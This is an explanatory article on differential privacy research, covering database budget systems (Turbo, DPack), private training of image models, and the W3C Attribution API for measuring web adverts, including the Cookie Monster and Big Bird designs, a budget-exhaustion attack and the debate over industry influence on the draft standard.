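Turbo (2023) saves privacy budget by reusing answers. It stores old results and also uses them to estimate how many records of each kind the database holds. Once that estimate is accurate enough, Turbo can answer new questions from it without using any privacy budget. An existing method did something similar but used so much budget checking its early, poor estimates that storing old answers alone worked better. Turbo skips those checks until the estimate has improved. In tests by Kostopoulou and colleagues on Covid and bike-hire data, the best alternative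 used 1.7 to 15.9 times as much budget as Turbo. Turbo works for counts, sums and averages, but not for training a model.

DPack, which Tholoniat, Cidon and colleagues (2022) first described and then published at a conference in 2025, is designed to fit as many jobs as possible into the available budget. For example, three blocks might each have a budget of 1, with one job needing 0.6 from all three and three other jobs each needing 0.7 from a different block. PrivateKube compares the largest amount each job needs from any block, so it runs the 0.6 job and has no room for the others. DPack takes account of the total each job needs and runs the other three. On a workload modelled on records from an Alibaba computing cluster, DPack ran 1.3 to 1.7 times as many jobs as PrivateKube's rule, but it was less fair. Of the jobs that requested no more than their fair share, DPack ran 60% and PrivateKube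 90%.

All of these systems rely on the company that holds the data to apply the limits honestly. Geambasu's later work on web advertising instead keeps privacy budgets on users' devices.

### Private training at Google

During her 2021 visit to Google, Geambasu worked on the accuracy that models lose when they are trained with differential privacy. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its error on a batch of examples. DP-SGD, the standard private method, computes each example's contribution to the adjustment separately, caps it so that no single example has much influence, and adds noise to the total. Most researchers had tried it only on small datasets such as MNIST.

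Kurakin, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy*, used DP-SGD to train networks on ImageNet. In early runs with batches of 1,024 images, their network reached 6.9% accuracy at an epsilon of 13. It came close to 46% only at an epsilon of about ten million, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. They raised accuracy to 47.9% at an epsilon of 10 by using much larger batches, training for longer, tuning carefully and first training the network without privacy on Places365, a public collection of photographs of places. This was still far below the 75% they reported for the same network without privacy. They also found that a smaller network often did better than a larger one, because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter.

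Others soon passed that figure. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reported 88.5% accuracy on ImageNet at an epsilon of 8. The researchers started with a powerful model already trained on other images without privacy, and used ImageNet only to refine it. The best result they cite for private training on ImageNet alone is 39.2%. Most of the progress therefore depends on treating the earlier images as public, and the privacy guarantee does not cover anyone who appears in them.

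Medical images show the same dependence. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), researchers trained models on five collections of chest X-rays. On one collection, a private model with an epsilon of up to 9 scored 52.4 when trained from scratch and 78.9 when pretrained on ImageNet. A non-private model with the same pretraining scored 88.2. The gap between private and non-private models can almost disappear on an easy task. The method in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) nearly matches non-private accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits at an epsilon of only 0.5.

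### Use outside the laboratory

Kurakin and colleagues wrote that lost accuracy and slow training kept companies from adopting differential privacy more widely. For databases, Kostopoulou and colleagues pointed to the problem of privacy budgets running out. Some systems then stop answering queries, but Kostopoulou and colleagues noted that one at LinkedIn resets the budget, which sacrifices privacy. Geambasu was also one of 24 researchers from universities and companies who wrote *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), which appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2024. They reviewed current practice and the best available methods, aiming to get differential privacy used more widely in real applications.

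Outsiders often cannot tell how strong a company's privacy guarantee is. The 2025 survey *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* found that epsilon varies more widely in industry than in academic research, and that organizations disclose too little about their settings. A team led by the computer scientist Salil Vadhan has launched a public registry of differential privacy deployments, according to Harvard's engineering school.

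## Privacy budgets in the browser: from research to a draft web standard

A shoe company that advertises on a news site wants to know whether people who saw the advert later bought the shoes. The news site knows which browsers displayed the advert, and the company knows who bought the shoes, but neither can match the two alone. For years advertisers matched them by tracking people from site to site with third-party cookies, which let an outside company recognize the same browser on every site that carries its code, and fingerprinting, which identifies a browser by its settings. Apple's Safari blocked third-party cookies in 2019 and Mozilla's Firefox in 2021. Browser makers have also been designing ways to measure adverts without tracking people.

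In 2024 Geambasu spoke about this problem at universities including MIT, Stanford and Harvard, in a talk titled "Privacy in Web Advertising: Opportunities, Challenges, and a Call to Action". In the abstract, she called the moment "pivotal" because most major browsers wanted to replace tracking. But a tool that protects privacy and still gives advertisers useful figures is hard to build, and large companies would not commit to switching off tracking without one. She argued that privacy researchers had to step in. Her own group did so through the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's technical standards.

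### From advert to noisy total

W3C's draft standard, *Attribution Level 1* (2026), proposes the Attribution API, a set of commands that websites can send to a browser. When the news site shows the shoe advert, it has the browser save a record, called an impression, with the advertiser's name and a category, such as which version of the advert appeared. The record stays on the person's device. When the person buys shoes, which counts as a conversion, the shop requests a report from the browser. The browser looks for matching impressions, assigns the value of the purchase to their categories, encrypts the result and sends it to the shop.

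The shop cannot read the report. It receives one for every valid request, even if the person never saw the advert, so it learns nothing from getting one. It collects reports from many browsers and sends them to an aggregation service, which sums them, adds random noise and returns a total for each category. The shop might learn that an advert about cushioning led to roughly 400 sales and one about style to roughly 250. In the draft's design, two independent operators run the service jointly, and individual reports stay secret as long as at least one operator is honest.

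The Attribution API limits repeated questions with a privacy budget, as Sage and PrivateKube did, but each browser keeps its own.

### Cookie Monster: paying only for what a device reveals

Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Cookie Monster*, compared designs from Google, Apple, Meta and Mozilla. In one of them, a central service kept a single budget for each advertiser that covered everybody. The others let each device keep its own budget, but nobody had worked out exactly what that guaranteed. The group showed that ordinary differential privacy does not describe such systems and that individual differential privacy does. This version makes a separate promise about each record $x$. For any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in $x$, and any set $S$ of possible results,

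$$P(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon_x}\, P(A(D') \in S).$$

Here a record is everything one device logged during one period, or epoch, which the W3C draft sets at a week. Because the privacy guarantee applies to a particular record, the browser can deduct from that week's budget according to how much the record could change the result. If the week has no relevant advert, the browser deducts nothing because the record can't affect the result.

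Tholoniat, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Big Bird*, give an example. A shop requests an epsilon of 0.2 and sets the maximum value of a purchase at 150. The aggregation service must add enough noise to hide a purchase of 150. A customer who spends 75 can change the total by only half as much, so the charge is

$$\frac{75}{150} \times 0.2 = 0.1.$$

If the customer saw relevant adverts in weeks 1 and 2 and bought in week 3, the browser deducts 0.1 from the budget for each of the first two weeks and nothing from the third. A central budget would lose the full 0.2 for everyone in all three weeks. Under the W3C draft, the deduction here is also 0.1. When the browser searches only one week, the draft at least halves the deduction from the shop's budget, because a change in that week's adverts cannot shift credit to or from another week.

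The team built Cookie Monster into Chrome and tested its budgeting against two systems of their own, one modelled on Meta and Mozilla's central budget and the other on Google's on-device design. One test used an artificial dataset published by the W3C group, with 24 million conversions for one large advertiser. With a budget of 1 per week, the central system answered 3 of 80 queries. Both on-device systems answered all 80, but the Google-style system consumed up to 206 times as much budget on average as Cookie Monster. Across the tests, Cookie Monster's answers were 1.16 to 2.88 times as accurate as the Google-style system's.

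The savings depend on most people having seen few relevant adverts. In the artificial dataset, only 1% of conversions had a matching advert. The team also used real records from the advertising company Criteo, but many impressions were missing from these records. When the team added nine artificial impressions for each conversion, Cookie Monster used almost as much budget as the Google-style system.

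Individual budgets also introduce an error that advertisers can't see directly. The remaining budget depends on which adverts a person saw, so the browser must keep it secret. Once a week's budget runs out, the browser silently leaves that week's adverts out of its reports, and the shop credits its adverts with too few sales. Tholoniat and colleagues proposed adding a second noisy count of how many reports this might have affected. In a deliberately heavy test, discarding results with an estimated error above 5% reduced the largest actual error from 21% to 4%, but left only 30% of the results.

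According to Columbia University's project page, Mozilla included the design in its draft for the W3C. The editors of the current draft credit Cookie Monster for the privacy architecture.

### Two leaks between advertisers

Cookie Monster and the W3C draft gave each querier, the party asking for a measurement, its own budget on every device. In *Big Bird*, presented at the SOSP operating systems conference in 2026, the group showed that the privacy guarantee of these budgets was unsound, because a querier can learn more about a person than its budget allows, even when no queriers share their results.

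Information can leak between advertisers through new data. Suppose a shoe shop and a hat shop compete for the same advertising space on a news site. The hat shop learns from its measurements which readers buy hats and bids more to reach them, so some readers see a hat advert where they would have seen one for shoes. The shoe shop's next measurement reflects what the hat shop learned, but the browser has not counted that information against the shoe shop's privacy budget.

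In the proof's extreme case, 100 queriers each spend an epsilon of 1 asking whether one person's record is in the database, and a new record appears for every noisy answer that points to yes. On average, about 30 new records appear if the person is absent and 70 if the person is present. Another querier can then count the records, also with an epsilon of 1, and be almost certain which is true. That budget should have made any result at most about 2.7 times as likely in one case as in the other. Cookie Monster's proof did not cover this situation because it assumed that all the data existed before anyone asked a question.

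A limit shared between queriers can leak information too. The draft already had such limits as a precaution against companies that pool their results. For example, several advertisers might measure how many people saw a campaign and request a detailed breakdown only if the number is high. Those breakdowns use up the shared budget on many devices. Another advertiser then gets lower totals than it expected and can infer that the campaign was widely seen, a leak that its own budget does not account for.

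Separate budgets would give a sound guarantee if every querier had entirely separate data and the shared limits never blocked a request. Tholoniat and colleagues thought these conditions almost certainly could not be met, and advised against weakening the shared limits to come closer to meeting them.

### One budget for everyone

Their remedy is a single weekly budget on each device that covers all queriers together. This budget counts everything the device reveals to anybody, so it includes whatever one querier learns through another's actions.

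A shared budget allows a new attack, in which one party uses up the budget for everyone. Any web domain can use the API, and domains are cheap. As in the Sybil attack on Vanish, one attacker can pose as many participants, but here the attack disables measurement rather than exposing private data. A malicious page could save adverts for dozens of domains that the attacker owns, then redirect the visitor through them while each requests a report. If the shared budget is eight times one querier's budget, eight domains can empty it in a single visit. For the rest of that week, honest shops would receive empty reports about the adverts the person saw.

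Big Bird's defence relies on the fact that, in honest advertising, a person sees an advert on one site and later buys something on another. It sets a weekly quota on the privacy loss that each impression site's adverts can cause, and another on the loss that each conversion site can trigger. It also lets a single click, or other deliberate action, bring in only two or three domains. More obvious defences work badly. An hourly limit on budget use would stop a sudden attack but not a slow one, and a limit on the number of requests would block harmless activity, because most honest requests use no budget.

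In the earlier example, the purchase may trigger two reports, one for the shop and one for an advertising company that works for it. Each costs 0.1 in weeks 1 and 2. The customer saw the first advert on a news site and the second on a blog:

| Budget or quota | Starting amount | Left in week 1 | Left in week 2 | Left in week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's own budget | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Advertising company's own budget | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
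| Shared budget | 4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4 |
| News site's impression quota | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Blog's impression quota | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Shop's conversion quota | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

If any budget or quota needed for a week is too low, the browser leaves out that week's adverts and deducts nothing. This also hinders careless attackers, because a request that relies on even one domain whose quota has run out takes nothing from the shared budget.

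The team tested Big Bird on 30 days of Criteo's records, adjusted to represent 1.4 million devices. Their simulated attacker controlled the ten busiest sites and 25 fake domains. Without an attack, the median error in honest advertisers' results was 5.2%. Under attack, a shared budget with no quotas raised it to 48.5%, while Big Bird kept it at 5.5%. An attacker who knew exactly how much quota remained on every device could raise Big Bird's error to 28.6%, though real attackers are unlikely to know this. When the attacker had this knowledge but controlled the sites ranked 41st to 50th instead, the error was 10.9%.

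The quotas have to be set carefully. An impression quota of 0.5 was so low that errors rose to 14% without any attack, and a quota of 5 let the ordinary attacker raise them to about 20%. Big Bird also does not stop bots from faking adverts or purchases to distort the totals, and it does not protect honest sites that work with malicious partners.

The larger difficulty is the size of the shared budget, which makes the guarantee numerically weak, though still sound. The tests used a budget of 8, which allows one device's data to make a result about 3,000 times as likely. Covering devices up to the 99th percentile of activity would have taken a budget of 32. These figures are for single days, because Criteo's device identifiers changed daily, and a week would probably need a larger budget.

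### What the W3C adopted

That June, Tholoniat (2025) sent the working group a draft of the paper and the code, including a version for Firefox. The group's editors had listed attacks on the shared budget as a problem to solve before the standard could go out for wide review. According to Tholoniat and colleagues, the draft standard has since adopted Big Bird's method and added a section on the flaw in separate budgets.

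The version of September 10, 2026 includes the shared weekly budget and the impression quotas. It has no separate conversion quota, but it charges each site's own budget to the site where the purchase happens, which has much the same effect. It also applies a stricter cap on domains, letting each user action switch the API on for only one further site.

The editors accept that neither condition for sound separate budgets can hold in practice. They still call those budgets the primary privacy protection and treat the shared budget as a fallback against coordinated attacks, because a shared budget large enough for many sites is too large to protect people meaningfully on its own. Tholoniat and colleagues disagree and keep the separate budgets only to make measurement more reliable. Under the editors' approach, users would depend mainly on the separate budgets, which are tighter but whose formal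 guarantee rests on assumptions that both groups reject.

In August 2026 the standard was in wide review. The September version is still a Working Draft, which W3C says does not imply its endorsement. The next formal stage is Candidate Recommendation.

### Who is writing the standard

The draft has six editors, two each from Google, Meta and Mozilla. Two of them, Benjamin Case of Meta and Martin Thomson of Mozilla, co-wrote *Big Bird*, and Case also co-wrote *Cookie Monster*. *Big Bird* discloses this and says that the changes went through the W3C's public process.

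Geambasu has ties to the companies as well. Her CV lists her as a contingent worker at Meta from January 2024. That year she and Case wrote two design reports for the W3C group, one of them also with Thomson and others. Meta later gave her $126,000 for "Privacy-preserving Web Advertising Standardization Efforts" in 2025–2026. According to a note in *Big Bird*, she worked part-time for Meta during the project and later for Google, but did the research solely as part of her work at Columbia. Tholoniat has also moved to Google.

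These connections helped the group get its results into the standard, including one that exposed a fault in its own earlier design. They also mean that some of the same people proposed the solution and edited the text that adopted it. Outsiders can check the published proofs and code, but critics of the standard are more concerned about who will benefit from it.

Standards work takes many hours of staff time, which large companies can spare more easily than small ones. According to Digiday's *Fears of Big Tech bias underpin debates around W3C's Attribution API*, the W3C overruled formal objections to the working group's charter from people who alleged conflicts of interest. Don Marti, who once took part in the W3C discussions, told Digiday that the API would favour search, social media and app-store adverts, from which Google, Meta and Apple earn money, over adverts on news sites. He argued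 that it would reward companies for showing adverts to people who were about to buy anyway, and so encourage them to collect more data to find those people. Toohey (2026) brought Marti's argument to a wider audience in *When Meta, Google, and Apple agree on "privacy," watch your wallet*. Angelina Eng, formerly of the advertising trade body IAB, complained instead that most marketers want the raw data, which the API is designed to withhold, so that they can build their own models.

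Aram Zucker-Scharff, an engineering manager at *The Washington Post* and co-chair of the W3C groups, replied that many parties review the proposals, including the W3C's senior engineers. He said the aim is to replace accidental uses of browser features with clear ones that people control. The draft requires browsers to let users switch the API off without websites being able to tell.

That addresses some of the worry about process, but not Marti's prediction about which adverts will gain. The draft's editors warn that crediting adverts for purchases people already intended to make gives a false impression of success. They recommend randomized trials, in which some people do not see the advert, but note that the web has no consistent way to assign people to groups across sites. They also acknowledge that fraudulent impressions are hard to detect when the records stay on people's devices.

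Geambasu's 2024 argument depended on the hope that a good alternative would persuade companies to give up tracking. Google has since stopped trying to phase out third-party cookies in Chrome, so advertisers could use the new API there and still track people.
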